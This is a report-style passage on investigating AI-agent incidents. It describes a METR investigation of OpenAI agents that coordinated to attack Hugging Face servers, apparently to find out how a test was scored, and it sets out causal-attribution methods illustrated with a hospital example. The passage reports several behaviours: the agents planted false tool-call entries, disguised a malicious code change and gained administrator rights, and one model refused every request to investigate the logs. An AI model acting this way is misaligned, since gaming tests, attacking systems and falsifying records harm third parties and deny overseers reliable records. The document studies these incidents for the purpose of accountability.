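The fullest outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra investigated with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. METR took no payment, but OpenAI gave it roughly $400,000 worth of free model use for the analysis.

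The agreement covered seven questions about events from 26 June to 13 July. It excluded the agents' earlier behaviour in training, their later attack on OpenAI's own systems, and the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and response. The investigators interviewed nine OpenAI researchers and could request data, but couldn't search the company's systems themselves.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except a general description of the scope and terms. It allowed 30 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, and the investigators had to paraphrase the others. METR states that the report notes any other redactions that were important to its conclusions.

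METR found that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the main message board, and that about 700 of these agents took part in the attack. About 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on an internal research model, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

Although the investigators worked in OpenAI's offices, they had only grey-box access. They could read transcripts that included the agents' reasoning, but they couldn't question the research model, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the attack. This preserved the model as evidence and prevented further damage, but it also ruled out replay during the investigation.

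### Discovering that most of the evidence was missing

By the end of their first visit, the investigators had about 285 transcripts. OpenAI had selected them by searching for signs of the known steps in the intrusion, so the selection depended on what the company already understood.

On the second visit, the investigators drew 100 random messages from the board and searched the transcripts for the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the investigators could trace only three of those. OpenAI repeated the check with about 300 such messages and estimated that the transcripts contained roughly 30 per cent of the relevant activity.

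The company then supplied 1,196 transcripts, selected with a simple search for references to the board. Some overlapped with the earlier ones, and the total came to about 1,300. In a new sample of 100 messages, the investigators traced 93 to the exact action that had written them and another six to a particular agent. METR concludes that its transcripts covered a bit over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the board between 7 and 13 July. The sample leaves some room for error, since the 95 per cent confidence interval for 93 out of 100 runs from about 86 to 97 per cent.

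Some activity is missing because the agents' working environments reset to an earlier state, and some transcripts seem to have ended early. The check also can't detect messages that are absent from the board. Some agents passed files through outside services, though METR believes this was a small part of the total.

The additional transcripts changed the investigators' account as well as their figures. The investigators had seen the word "PHASEONE" in many messages and thought it was a stage in one of the agents' projects. On the third visit, they learned that it was the name of an agent that had assigned work to many others.

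The hospital can use the same check. Its investigators could draw 100 appointments at random from the calendar and look for the ranking and the summary behind each one. If they found both for only 30, they would know to ask for more records before drawing conclusions.

### Estimating the missing times

The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no timestamps for individual actions. OpenAI said it couldn't reconstruct those timestamps within the available time and computing capacity, so the investigators estimated them.

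They looked for moments when an agent had happened to see the real time, for instance because it had asked its computer for the date. They then spread the steps between two such moments evenly. Suppose an agent saw 14:00 at step 100 and 14:30 at step 160. Step 120 is a third of the way between them, so its estimated time is

14:00 + (120 − 100)/(160 − 100) × 30 minutes = 14:10

The estimate can be wrong because steps take different amounts of time. If a command at step 105 ran for 20 minutes, step 120 would actually have happened at about 14:23.

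To test the method, the investigators hid a known time and estimated it from the others. In about 139,000 such tests, the median error was about 12 seconds, and 99.8 per cent of the estimates were within five minutes. These results overstate the method's accuracy because known times tend to occur close together. The worst estimate was about nine hours off, and METR warns that errors of hours are possible near the start or end of a transcript, or where known times are sparse.

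OpenAI also retrieved the exact times of 20 actions. Ten were moments when an agent had seen the time, and the investigators' figures for these were accurate to within a few seconds. The other ten fell between such moments, and the estimates were accurate to within a few minutes. Ten is a small sample, though. If a quarter of all estimates were badly wrong, ten random checks would still find none of these errors about 6 per cent of the time.

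The published timelines offer another comparison.

| Event | METR | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| First use of the main board, 8 July | About 23:00 | 16:01 |
| An agent shares working Hugging Face credentials, 10 July | About 09:40, two credentials | 09:41, 14 credentials |
| A Hugging Face server discloses internal data, 11 July | About 04:40 | 04:38 |
| Agents run their own commands on a Hugging Face server, 11 July | About 16:00 | 16:07 |

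The last three times agree closely, but the numbers of credentials don't. The times in the first row differ by seven hours, probably because the organisations counted different events. According to METR, the agent that started the board discovered it could create folders there about seven hours before it used one to leave a message for others. Each organisation drew on the other's work, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two separate investigations would be.

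METR concludes that the agents mainly wanted to find out how the test was scored, whereas OpenAI describes an attempt to find or steal solutions. Two investigations can therefore agree on the sequence of events almost to the minute and still differ on the motive, because they have to infer it from the agents' reasoning and messages.

### False entries and restricted access

METR found false entries for tool calls in 96 of the transcripts, about 7 per cent, and considers this a minimum because its automated search missed some cases. These entries misrepresented what an agent had done or what it had received in return. All the entries METR found were small, obvious tests. It looked for subtler ones and found none, but can't rule them out.

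The copy of the message board raises a similar doubt. OpenAI made it on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator rights that could have let them change or delete messages. METR thinks the agents are unlikely to have altered the board significantly, partly because they had little reason to.

The investigators had to trust OpenAI for several other checks. The company supplied the 20 exact times, attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and said that replacing a server on 6 July had erased an earlier message board. An outside investigator with the power to search the company's systems could have tested these statements.

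One critic publicly objected that OpenAI had set extremely restrictive terms and then taken credit for an independent investigation. The critic called for investigators to have the access and editorial independence that the NTSB has in aviation, and suggested requiring such investigations after severe enough incidents. METR defends the investigation as a good precedent because OpenAI brought outsiders in early and gave them more data when they asked.

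But METR also admits that its investigators worried a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. Although they stand by their conclusions, the admission supports the critic's case for compulsory investigations, because an investigator with legal powers doesn't depend on companies' invitations.

### Using AI systems to read the logs

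Many of the transcripts contained millions of tokens. Even if each had only one million, a person reading 250 words a minute would need more than 30 working years to finish all 1,300. The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. These agents searched every transcript for twelve kinds of behaviour, such as deleting messages or alerting humans, and wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis.

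The results were unreliable. One analysis agent overlooked a large amount of data when it prepared an early chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. One summarised how an agent had disguised a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, but did not make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators checked what they could by hand, but often had to accept the agents' analysis.

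Greenblatt, who did most of the transcript analysis, half-jokingly called the work a "slop-vestigation". He noted that the analysis agents were about as capable as the agents under investigation. Some of the agents under investigation ran on the same model as the analysis agents. METR says it might not have noticed if its analysis agents had lied, but also that an investigation like this would have been completely infeasible in the time available without AI.

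*How good are slop-vestigators?* describes a later benchmark of how well models do this kind of work. It was built from the public records of the German wiki that OpenAI's agents had filled with messages, rather than from the Hugging Face transcripts. The researchers extracted 38 findings from the human investigators' report. They then gave twelve models the wiki's logs and asked each for a report of up to 3,000 words, without telling it what the humans had found.

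Claude Opus 5 had the highest average score, at 51.5 per cent. Coverage of the findings counts for 70 per cent of the score, and the quality of the summary counts for the rest. Models usually scored higher with more time. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 29 per cent with ten minutes and 48.6 per cent with two hours, but GPT-6 Astra and one other model did worse with two hours than with 30 minutes.

The scores are rough. Another model, Claude Fable 5.1, did the grading. Its marks were within 0.1 of the researchers' own in 26 of 30 cases, but the researchers had seen its marks and adjusted some of theirs. The word limit also lowered the scores of models that found facts but chose badly which ones to include. When the researchers allowed 5,000 words, Astra's coverage of the findings rose by six percentage points.

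Refusals were another problem. Fable 5.1 declined every request to investigate the logs, and Opus 5 switched to the older Opus 4.8 partway through every two-hour run. METR had similar trouble until OpenAI gave it a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without the filters that block hacking content. An investigator should arrange this kind of access in advance, because attack logs look much like a request for help with an attack.

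OpenAI's models were much less likely than others to trace the wiki messages to an AI company. They were also reluctant to do so when the researchers changed the names in the logs to make the agents appear to be Anthropic's, and the test found no statistically significant bias toward their own developer. The models may require more evidence before they name a company. Whatever the reason, an investigator who relies on one developer's models could miss an important explanation, so it makes sense to have a second developer's model read the same logs.

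### Why missing evidence is harder to find

In the wiki test, every answer was in the data. The researchers had started with 40 findings and dropped two that the logs couldn't support. A model could do well without checking where the logs came from, whether somebody had altered them or what other evidence might exist.

The Hugging Face investigators had to ask all of those questions. From their first 285 transcripts, a model could have written a fluent and mostly accurate account that left out most of the agents involved. The transcripts gave little sign of this. The investigators discovered the problem by comparing them with the message board, and they needed OpenAI's cooperation to solve it. *How good are slop-vestigators?* acknowledges that its test doesn't cover these abilities, and offers a guess from experience that models aren't good at asking for more information.

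At the hospital, logs kept for 265 days would include every faulty summary but not the origin of the ranking agent's note. An AI system reading them might present the summariser's fault as the whole explanation, so the investigators should have it list every item the agents used whose origin is missing from the logs. The note would be on that list, and the investigators could then look for the February entries in the hospital's backups.

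## Testing which action caused the harm

Suppose the hospital's backups supply the missing logs, so the investigators can trace the 10 March patient's case from letter to appointment. They confirm that the summary dropped the word "urgent" from her letter and that the ranking agent also had its note. They now need to find out whether her June appointment would have been earlier without these two faults.

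### The but-for test

Lawyers usually begin with the but-for test, which counts an action as a cause if the harm would not have happened without it. The test works well for a patient referred on 25 February, when the note was the only fault. The note is a but-for cause of her delay if she would have had an early appointment without it.

By 10 March there are two faults, the word missing from the summary and the note. Assume for now that either one alone always sends an urgent patient to the routine queue. If the investigators imagine the case with only one fault corrected, the other still delays her. So neither fault passes the test, although she would have had an early appointment with neither fault present. The summariser's supplier could blame the note, the ranking agent's supplier could blame the summary, and both would be applying the test correctly.

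Someone could also deliberately spread a harmful act across interchangeable agents so that removing any one of them would not change the outcome. Sardianos and colleagues call this "attribution laundering".

Lawyers faced the same problem long before AI, for example when two separate fires reached a house and either would have destroyed it. One answer is the NESS test, under which a cause is a necessary element of a sufficient set of conditions. The note and the agents' ordinary operation were together enough to delay the patient, but the agents' ordinary operation alone was not. The same is true of the missing word, so both count as causes. Du and Chen (2026) prove that the method in *Audita*, their design for auditing groups of AI agents and robots, agrees with the NESS test in models where adding a fault never prevents the harm.

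### The modified Halpern-Pearl definition

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed a formal definition of an actual cause, and Halpern published a modified version in 2015. The definition starts from a causal model, which is a set of variables and rules for how each depends on the others. In the hospital's model, N = 1 means the ranking agent has its note, S = 1 means the summary lacks the word, and D = 1 means the appointment is late. If either fault is enough to make the appointment late, the rule is D = N ∨ S, where ∨ means "or".

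Call the suspected events X, their actual values x, and the harm φ. X = x is an actual cause of φ if it meets three conditions:

1. **Occurrence.** X = x and φ both happened.
2. **Dependence.** There are different values x′ for X, and a (possibly empty) set W of other variables with actual values w, such that [X ← x′, W ← w] ¬φ. In words, changing X while holding W as it actually was prevents the harm.
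3. **Minimality.** No smaller part of X meets the conditions of occurrence and dependence.

The note alone is not a cause. Setting N to 0 leaves S at 1, so the appointment is still late, and holding S at its actual value changes nothing. The missing word alone is not a cause for the same reason. Setting both N and S to 0 prevents the delay, and neither can be left out, so the cause is the pair and each fault is part of it.

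If the delay required both faults, the rule would be D = N ∧ S, where ∧ means "and". Correcting either fault would then prevent the delay, so each would be a cause on its own. The verdict therefore depends on the rule, which the hospital doesn't yet know.

Holding other variables fixed matters when a second mechanism would have caused the same harm. Suppose a fourth agent checks the urgent queue each night and moves patients back to the routine queue when the urgent queue is too full. A patient referred in February goes straight to the routine queue because of the note. Without the note, she would have joined the urgent queue and the fourth agent would have moved her back, so the note is not a but-for cause. But the fourth agent never moved her. If the investigators hold that fact fixed and remove the note, she gets an early appointment, so the note is an actual cause under the modified definition.

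The investigators may hold W only at its actual values. Under the original definition, they could also change other variables, such as setting S to 0 while testing the note, so each of two sufficient faults counts as a cause by itself.

### Degrees of responsibility

In 2004 Hana Chockler and Halpern proposed grading causes by their degree of responsibility, which is 1/(1 + k), where k is the smallest number of other variables that would have to change before the suspected one became decisive. In a vote of 11 to 0, five other votes would have to change before any one voter could decide the result, so each voter's degree is 1/6. In a vote of 6 to 5, each of the six winning voters has a degree of 1. The degrees need not add up to 1, so they are not shares of responsibility.

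In the hospital case, the note would be decisive only if one other fault were removed first. The note therefore has a degree of responsibility of 1/2, as does the missing word.

HANSARD, the architecture that Sardianos and colleagues propose, replaces this measure with the size of the compensation set, which is the number of agents whose inaction the investigators had to hold fixed to reveal the cause. In the example with the overnight check, the size is one. HANSARD doesn't use k because its method follows the modified definition, which forbids changing other variables from their actual values, so k would always be zero.

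Du and Chen also use the modified definition but still assign degrees of responsibility. They divide 1 by the sum of the number of events in the cause and the number held fixed. For the pair of faults this is 1/(2 + 0), so each fault again has a degree of 1/2. HANSARD's objection therefore holds for the original counting rule, but it doesn't rule out every way of grading responsibility.

The choice of definition can greatly affect how responsibility is assigned. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2022) tested several definitions on simulated games of Goofspiel, a card game. The modified definition often violated two properties treated as desirable in the paper. Correcting for this changed the agents' degrees of responsibility, with the largest total change ranging from 50 to 112 per cent depending on the method.

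### Replaying one referral

Formal definitions assume that investigators already know how the variables depend on one another. They can find out through replay. They restore the recorded inputs, settings and model versions, and use recorded tool responses instead of live calls so that the test can't take real actions, such as booking an appointment. They run the system many times without changes, then correct one element, run the system the same number of times again and compare the outcomes.

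Correcting the summary means inserting the word "urgent" into the text that the ranking agent receives. Correcting the note means deleting its claim that letters in this template are routine. HANSARD normally measures an effect by suppressing an entire agent or event, but without any summary the ranking agent would have nothing to rank. The formulas below therefore apply HANSARD's method to the two faults rather than to whole agents.

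The recorded tool responses may not be enough for a corrected run. On 10 March the booking agent requested only routine slots from the calendar. The corrected run will request urgent ones, so the investigators also need the calendar's history to see which urgent slots were available at the time.

Suppose they run each of four conditions 200 times and count an appointment as late if it is more than 14 days after the referral.

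| Condition | Late appointments | Share | Effect of the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| As recorded | 190 of 200 | 95% | |
| Summary corrected | 180 of 200 | 90% | 0.05 |
| Note corrected | 178 of 200 | 89% | 0.06 |
| Both corrected | 20 of 200 | 10% | 0.85 |

Correcting one fault barely helps, but correcting both gets the patient an appointment within 14 days in nine-tenths of the runs. This is close to the rule D = N ∨ S, with some randomness. The remaining delays may occur because there are few free slots.

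The 95 per cent interval for the effect of the word missing from the summary is about −0.001 to 0.101, and for the note's effect it is 0.007 to 0.113. HANSARD counts an event as a cause if the lower end of the interval is above a threshold the investigators declare. With a threshold of zero, only the note would pass, because of a difference of two runs in 200. With a threshold of 0.02, both would fail. The joint effect, whose interval is 0.80 to 0.90, would pass either threshold easily. The investigators should therefore choose the threshold before they see the results, and test the faults together as well as separately.

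The number of runs needed to test every combination grows quickly. The ranking session described earlier had 61 items, which form 1,830 possible pairs. At 200 runs each, the pairs alone would take 366,000 runs. HANSARD limits how many agents or events the search may hold fixed and reports that limit. If the search finds nothing, investigators may say only that they found no cause within the limit, and can't use the result to clear anyone.

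### The synergy residual and the Shapley shares

HANSARD's synergy residual, ρ, compares the effect of correcting everything together with the sum of the separate effects:

ρ = (0.85 − 0.05 − 0.06)/0.85 ≈ 0.87

A value near 1 means that the harm came from the combination and that no single correction would have reduced it much. This exposes attribution laundering, because spreading an act across more agents raises the residual. The value of 0.87 doesn't mean that 87 per cent of the delay was nobody's fault. Sardianos and colleagues also warn against treating the remaining 0.13 as the part that individuals caused.

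A high residual also doesn't prove bad intent. Engineers often install duplicate components so that a system keeps working when one fails, and this creates the same pattern. Nobody has yet calibrated the residual on cases with known causes.

HANSARD uses the Shapley value, a method from cooperative game theory, to divide the joint effect between the faults. The method averages what each correction adds over every possible order of the corrections. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) applies it to agents whose actions have uncertain results.

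Correcting the summary lowers the chance of a late appointment by 0.05 if done first and by 0.85 − 0.06 = 0.79 if done after correcting the note, for an average of 0.42. For the note, the two figures are 0.06 and 0.80, and the average is 0.43. These averages are the two shares, and they add up to the joint effect of 0.85.

A share of 0.42 is neither the probability that the missing word caused the delay nor the fraction of any compensation that the summariser's supplier should pay. With 200 runs, the difference between 0.42 and 0.43 is too small to matter. The hospital also can't tell from the shares whether correcting one fault would have been enough. For example, if the delay had required both faults, correcting either one would have lowered the proportion of late runs from 95 to 10 per cent.

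| | Either fault is nearly enough | The delay requires both |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of correcting the summary | 0.05 | 0.85 |
| Effect of correcting the note | 0.06 | 0.85 |
| Effect of correcting both | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Synergy residual | 0.87 | −1 |
| Shapley shares | 0.42 and 0.43 | 0.425 each |

The shares are almost identical in the two cases, but repairing only the summariser would have prevented few of the delays in the hospital's actual case and nearly all of them in the alternative case. The hospital can see this difference only from the residual, so it should report the residual alongside the shares.

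Friedenberg and Halpern give the main argument for the Shapley value in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (2019). They show that it is the only way to divide a group's blame among its members that satisfies certain desirable properties. *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) notes an objection, which is that an agent may receive more blame simply because it contributed more to the task.

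Shapley shares can also point to the wrong component. *FunnelAudit* (2026) compared scores of this kind with an exact test of responsibility for each incident in recommender systems, where many controls decide which items a user sees. When the complaint was that an item appeared, the control with the highest score was responsible in at least 96 per cent of cases. When the complaint was that an item was missing, the figure fell to between 25 and 61 per cent. The score averages over many hypothetical configurations, including some in which the incident would never have happened.

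### From the late appointment to the late diagnosis

The replay ends with an appointment date, so the investigators still need medical evidence to link the delay to the late diagnosis. Suppose a specialist judges that an appointment in March would have had a 40 per cent chance of catching the disease at an earlier stage. The chance that correcting both faults would have spared her the late diagnosis is then roughly 0.85 × 0.4 = 0.34, which is less than half despite the strong evidence from the replay. The specialist's estimate would rest on how quickly such diseases usually advance, and the hospital's comparison of patient groups gives only an average.

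Under the 14-day limit, a patient who waits 15 days and one who waits 90 both count as late, although the longer wait is much more likely to affect the diagnosis. The specialist needs to know the length of the wait, so the investigators should keep the full distribution of dates from the 200 runs.

### When a replay differs from the original

A replay can diverge from the original run even when the restored records match the originals exactly. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) saved 24 intermediate states from a test environment in which tools sometimes failed at random. They compared continuations from the saved copies with the original runs, using fixed actions instead of a language model. Of the 24 restored runs, 9 diverged from the original at a failure rate of 5 per cent, and 20 diverged at a failure rate of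 20 per cent.

The snapshots left out the position in the sequence of random numbers, so every copy started from the same wrong position. Comparing the copies with one another would have missed the error, because the five copies of each state agreed in all 24 cases. Comparing only the final scores would also have missed it, because they never differed. When the researchers restored the position too, all the runs matched the originals. The experiment doesn't show how much such errors would change a real model's behaviour.

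Pakhomov and Nijkamp want every causal claim to come with a measured rate of agreement between restored and original runs. The hospital's unchanged condition is a start, but it covers only one patient, so its 95 per cent can be compared with only one original outcome. A much better check would be to replay several hundred other referrals unchanged and count how often each patient gets the recorded ranking.

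Exact replay is demanding even when the hospital runs the model itself. Du and Chen require fixed model weights and run each replay alone on an idle server, because processing several requests together can slightly alter the arithmetic. When the model runs on a provider's servers, they settle for repeated runs, a confidence interval and a score for how closely the replayed actions match the recorded ones.

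A retired model hinders only some tests. The investigators can correct the summary without the old summariser by typing in the missing word, but they need the ranking agent's original model because an improved successor might ignore the note.

Investigators also have to decide where the replay should begin. By 10 March the note had been influencing the queue for 18 days. Deleting it on that date leaves the patient in a queue the note has already reshaped, so the test measures only the note's direct influence on her ranking. To measure its full effect, investigators have to start the replay on 20 February and include every referral since then. Similarly, correcting one patient's summary may give her an open slot she would not get if they corrected every patient's summary.

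Human decisions add further uncertainty because nobody can rerun a clerk's decision as it would have been in March. Suppose staff check urgent rankings and downgraded one in ten of them in other months. If they had done the same here, the joint effect of correcting both faults would fall by a tenth, from 0.85 to 0.765. The investigators can report a range of 0.765 to 0.85, but they should state that it is based on how staff behaved in other cases.

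Extra conditions can strengthen the test. Replacing the note with a harmless one of the same length would show whether the agent reacted to the note's content or only to a longer input. Inserting the note into a referral from another clinic would show whether it can cause a delay where there was none. The investigators could also present the same note as a message from a user. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite an experiment in which models became 23 to 93 percentage points more likely to correct a wrong claim when it no longer appeared as their own thought.

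### Automated attribution from logs

Replay takes time, so researchers have tried asking a language model to read the log and identify the action that caused the failure. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Who&When benchmark to test this. It contains 184 labelled failures from 127 multi-agent systems that were trying to answer real-world questions. Each label gives the agent and step of the earliest decisive error, the first mistake whose correction would have turned failure into success.

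Three experts spent about 84 hours in total on the labels. They were unsure about 15 to 30 per cent of their labels and settled those by discussion. The researchers then tested three ways of using a model to find the error: giving it the whole log at once, showing it one step at a time, or having it repeatedly choose which half of the log contained it.

The whole-log method identified the agent most accurately, averaging 53.5 per cent. The step-by-step method was the most accurate at identifying the exact step, at 14.2 per cent, compared with about 12 per cent expected from random guessing. Step accuracy fell to nearly zero on the longest logs, which had 93 to 130 steps.

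The results were better in aggregate. In the one hand-built system, all three methods identified the agent that most often made the decisive error. A hospital could therefore use such a tool to decide which agent to examine first, even if it can't rely on the answer for any single patient.

These scores come from GPT-4o and other models of its time, so they are a poor guide to what current models can do. *Audita* and other papers from 2026 still quote them as a baseline. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) treats them as a snapshot from one dataset and advises against using them as a general threshold for automation.

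Many of the newer results come from different tests, which makes progress hard to measure. *EAGER* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) matches new failures against earlier ones in the same system. On three open-source systems, it diagnosed failures with F1 scores of 63, 70 and 79 per cent, a measure that combines the share of failures found with the share of alarms that were correct. The method relies on failures recurring, so it would be less useful for the hospital's first case of a missing word.

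Du and Chen report that, on teams of agents solving mathematics problems, their method's error in assigning responsibility is about a third of that of a model acting as judge. On CulpaBench, a set of invented incidents modelled on real robot accidents, the method exactly recovered the responsibility built into the incidents. It also assigned no blame for genuine accidents, whereas the judge models always blamed at least one agent. Du and Chen built CulpaBench themselves and assume that agents influence one another only through recorded messages, so the method may do less well on the incomplete records of a real investigation.

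The Who&When definition has a problem that better reading can't solve. In the hospital, correcting either fault alone usually doesn't change the outcome, so there may be no decisive error to find, in which case a tool that has to name one will mislead the investigators.

Counting labels across many logs can mislead if most of the tests deliver their attacks the same way. Pakhomov and Nijkamp examined 9,199 successful attacks on agents and found that about 85 per cent had arrived through responses from online services, but about 85 per cent of the labelled test tasks were designed to deliver their attack that way. After adjustment for the type of attack and behaviour, the odds ratio for services compared with local files was 1.15, with an interval from 0.63 to 2.02, so the data don't show that services were more dangerous.

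### Automated attribution by replay

Other tools run the experiment. *CausalFlow* (2026) has a model propose several corrections to a step, reruns everything after it, and marks the step as responsible if any correction leads to success. When outcomes are random, this rule marks too many steps as responsible. In the hospital example, 5 per cent of runs give an early appointment by luck when nothing is changed. With ten attempts, the chance of at least one lucky success is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent, even if the corrections do nothing.

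Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, compares whole distributions of outcomes and reports confidence intervals. His open-source tool holds the steps before the suspected one as recorded, intervenes, and lets the agent decide everything afterwards. It offers five interventions:

| Intervention | At the hospital |
|---|---|
| Draw the same decision again | Have the ranking agent rank the patient again from the same input |
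| Force a different action | Put the patient in the urgent queue |
| Replace what a tool returned | Give the booking agent a calendar with more free slots |
| Edit the history | Restore the missing word, or delete the note |
| Change the model from that step onwards | Replace the ranking agent's model with an older version |

By default, the tool looks for the cause by redrawing decisions. But redrawing an early step also redraws every later one, so a harmless early step can seem to matter. Shah therefore locates the cause at the latest step where a new draw still changes the outcome significantly. In his example, a customer's message tricks an agent into giving a refund. The step that issues the refund only carries out a decision made one step earlier, so Shah locates the cause at that earlier step.

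Redrawing an agent's action from the same input works when the agent made an unlucky choice. At the hospital, the ranking agent sends the patient to the routine queue in 95 per cent of runs because its input is wrong, so redrawing its action would reveal little. The investigators would have to edit the history instead, and to know what to edit, they must already suspect the note or the summary.

For faults that interact, the tool estimates Shapley values. Shah tested it on an artificial system that failed only when two steps both went wrong. The estimates were 0.44 and 0.45 for those steps and about zero for a third. They summed to 0.909, and the correct total was 0.91. This confirms the calculation works when the causes are known. Shah did not validate the method on real incidents, and it does not cover tools with real side effects.

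Replay is still rare in this field. Pakhomov and Nijkamp had two language models classify 41 papers on agent failures. One model identified a single paper that restored a working intermediate state and continued the same agent from there, and the other identified three.

### Formal measures and human judgment

A hospital board or a court may not divide responsibility the way the formulas do. Saxena and colleagues (2026) compared formal models of causation with people's judgments in *Responsibility in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision-Making*. According to Sardianos and colleagues, no formal measure consistently matched those judgments. HANSARD therefore reports the evidence and the measures but gives no verdict.

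Earlier evidence was more favourable to the Chockler-Halpern measure. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) cites a 2010 experiment by Gerstenberg and Lagnado in which the measure was better than competing models at predicting how people allocated responsibility. The measure may capture how people think about some group outcomes but not work for longer sequences of decisions.

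A mismatch doesn't by itself show that the formula is wrong. Parakh et al. (2026) had people play a game in which they made a series of decisions with several AI agents. When the players saw the outcome only at the end, they often failed to identify which decisions had led to a poor result. The investigators in November face a much longer delay, so they shouldn't use their first impression to check the replay.

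People may also have good reasons to depart from the formulas. The Shapley shares treat the note and the missing word almost equally, but they don't account for what anyone knew or should have done. A board might therefore judge the summary more harshly if the supplier had released the new version without testing it.

### Causes in training, design and management

The replay can show that the missing word mattered, but not why the summariser dropped it. If investigators rerun the clinic's letters and only the new version of the summariser drops the word, the cause is something the provider changed between versions, and they should stop looking for a mistake on 10 March.

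Real incidents often have several possible causes of this kind. In the invented case of the financial assistant, Dehghantanha and Homayoun list five: poisoned training data, a corrupted document, a route for malicious instructions, a model update and weak controls on the transaction tool. A search that considered only the assistant's individual decisions would miss all of them. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) cites a study of more than 1,600 agent runs, which found that poor coordination and design caused as much harm as individual models' errors.

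A high synergy residual is another reason to look at the design, since it may mean that the system lacked a safeguard against several faults at once. The hospital could have used a program that searches each original letter for the word "urgent" and sends any match to the urgent queue. Suppose the investigators add this program to the replay and it alone lowers the share of late appointments from 95 to 10 per cent, and also correcting the faults brings no further improvement.

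Adding the missing safeguard as a third candidate changes the Shapley shares to about 0.55 for the safeguard and about 0.15 each for the summary and the note. The residual falls from 0.87 to about −0.13, because one change would now have prevented most of the delay. Only the list of candidates has changed, not the facts of the patient's case. Anyone who chooses the list can shift the shares, so the investigators should publish it with the results.

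It is also hard to decide which missing safeguards to count as causes. The hospital could have added a hundred checks, and the absence of each would be a cause in the same sense. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* argues that being able to catch an error shouldn't make a checker responsible for it unless somebody gave the checker that duty. Du and Chen likewise treat an omission as a possible cause only if somebody had a duty to act.

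Duties matter for actions too. The clinic's letter is a but-for cause of the late appointment, since there would have been no appointment without a referral, but the clinic did nothing wrong by sending it. Du and Chen describe how an attacker could exploit this difference between causing a harm and being at fault for it. A malicious agent behaves well unless a certain innocent agent has sent a message, in which case it issues a harmful command that cites the message. If investigators remove the message in a replay, the harm disappears, so the innocent agent appears fully responsible. Under Du and Chen's method, an agent is culpable only if it broke a registered duty and the breach made a difference to the outcome.

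Management decisions are harder to replay, but the investigators can sometimes calculate what a different decision would have achieved. Suppose the hospital approved the new summariser without a trial, and the fault affected 100 of the 2,000 letters. A trial on 30 randomly chosen letters would have had a 79 per cent chance (1 − 0.95³⁰) of including at least one faulty summary. Someone would still have had to compare that summary with its letter and notice the missing word. If the hospital's rules required such a trial, the decision to skip it explains the six weeks of errors better than anything the agents did on 10 March.

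## Turning a finding into a correction

Suppose the investigators establish that the note and the missing word together delayed one clinic's urgent patients. Neither fault has caused harm since April, but both will return if a clinic goes back to the old template. To prevent that, somebody has to change the agents or the way the hospital uses them. Information about a harm counts as corrective feedback only if it leads to such a change.

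### The chain from harm to correction

A harm that surfaces late leads to a correction only if people notice it, link it to the AI system, reconstruct what happened, attribute the harm to the right cause, and act on the result. The pass rates below for these five steps are invented.

| Step | Pass rate | Share of all late harms still in the chain |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | 0.5 | 50% |
| Link | 0.6 | 30% |
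| Reconstruct | 0.5 | 15% |
| Attribute | 0.4 | 6% |
| Act | 0.7 | 4.2% |

Only about 4 per cent of late-surfacing harms lead to a correction, although at least 40 per cent of the harms that reach each step get through it. If attribution, the weakest step, always succeeded, the share corrected would rise only to 10.5 per cent.

Multiplying the rates is correct if each one covers only the harms that passed the previous step. If someone measured each rate across all late harms, multiplying them is correct only if the steps are independent. They probably aren't, because an organisation that keeps good logs is also likely to employ people who read them.

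Suppose half of all late harms happen at well-prepared organisations, with pass rates of 0.8, 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.9. The other half happen at badly prepared ones, with rates of 0.2, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.5. The averages are the same as in the table, but 18 per cent of harms now lead to a correction. The well-prepared organisations correct 36 per cent of their harms and the others fewer than one in a thousand.

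Dependence between the steps can also lower the result. A harm spread over thousands of people is easier to notice in a count but harder to attribute to one cause, so the harms that pass the first step may be the ones that fail the fourth. With these averages, the result could in principle be anything from zero to 40 per cent.

Ordinary medicine has a rough real-world counterpart. *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, a 2025 report by the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), covers patients on Medicare, the public insurance mainly for older people. Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* gives the counts. Of 266 harms the inspectors identified, the hospitals' own systems had captured 94. Of the 48 captured harms on which the inspectors had enough information, hospitals had investigated 17, and 11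 of those investigations led to an improvement.

If those 48 were typical, about 8 per cent of the harms led to an improvement (94/266 × 11/48). The figure could be nearer 12 per cent, because the inspectors couldn't tell whether hospitals had captured another 16 per cent of the harms. Most of these harms probably appeared during the hospital stay, so late harms probably lead to improvements less often.

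The survey also gives a reason to doubt that recording and investigating are independent steps. Staff often failed to record an event because they didn't consider it a harm, and hospitals gave similar reasons for not investigating recorded events, such as that the harm was a known complication. A late-stage diagnosis is easy to dismiss for such reasons at every step.

Hospitals' apparent improvement since 2012 may reflect a broader measure. HHS OIG's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* put the share of harm captured that year at 14 per cent, but it covered only incident reporting systems, and the later figure includes other kinds of surveillance.

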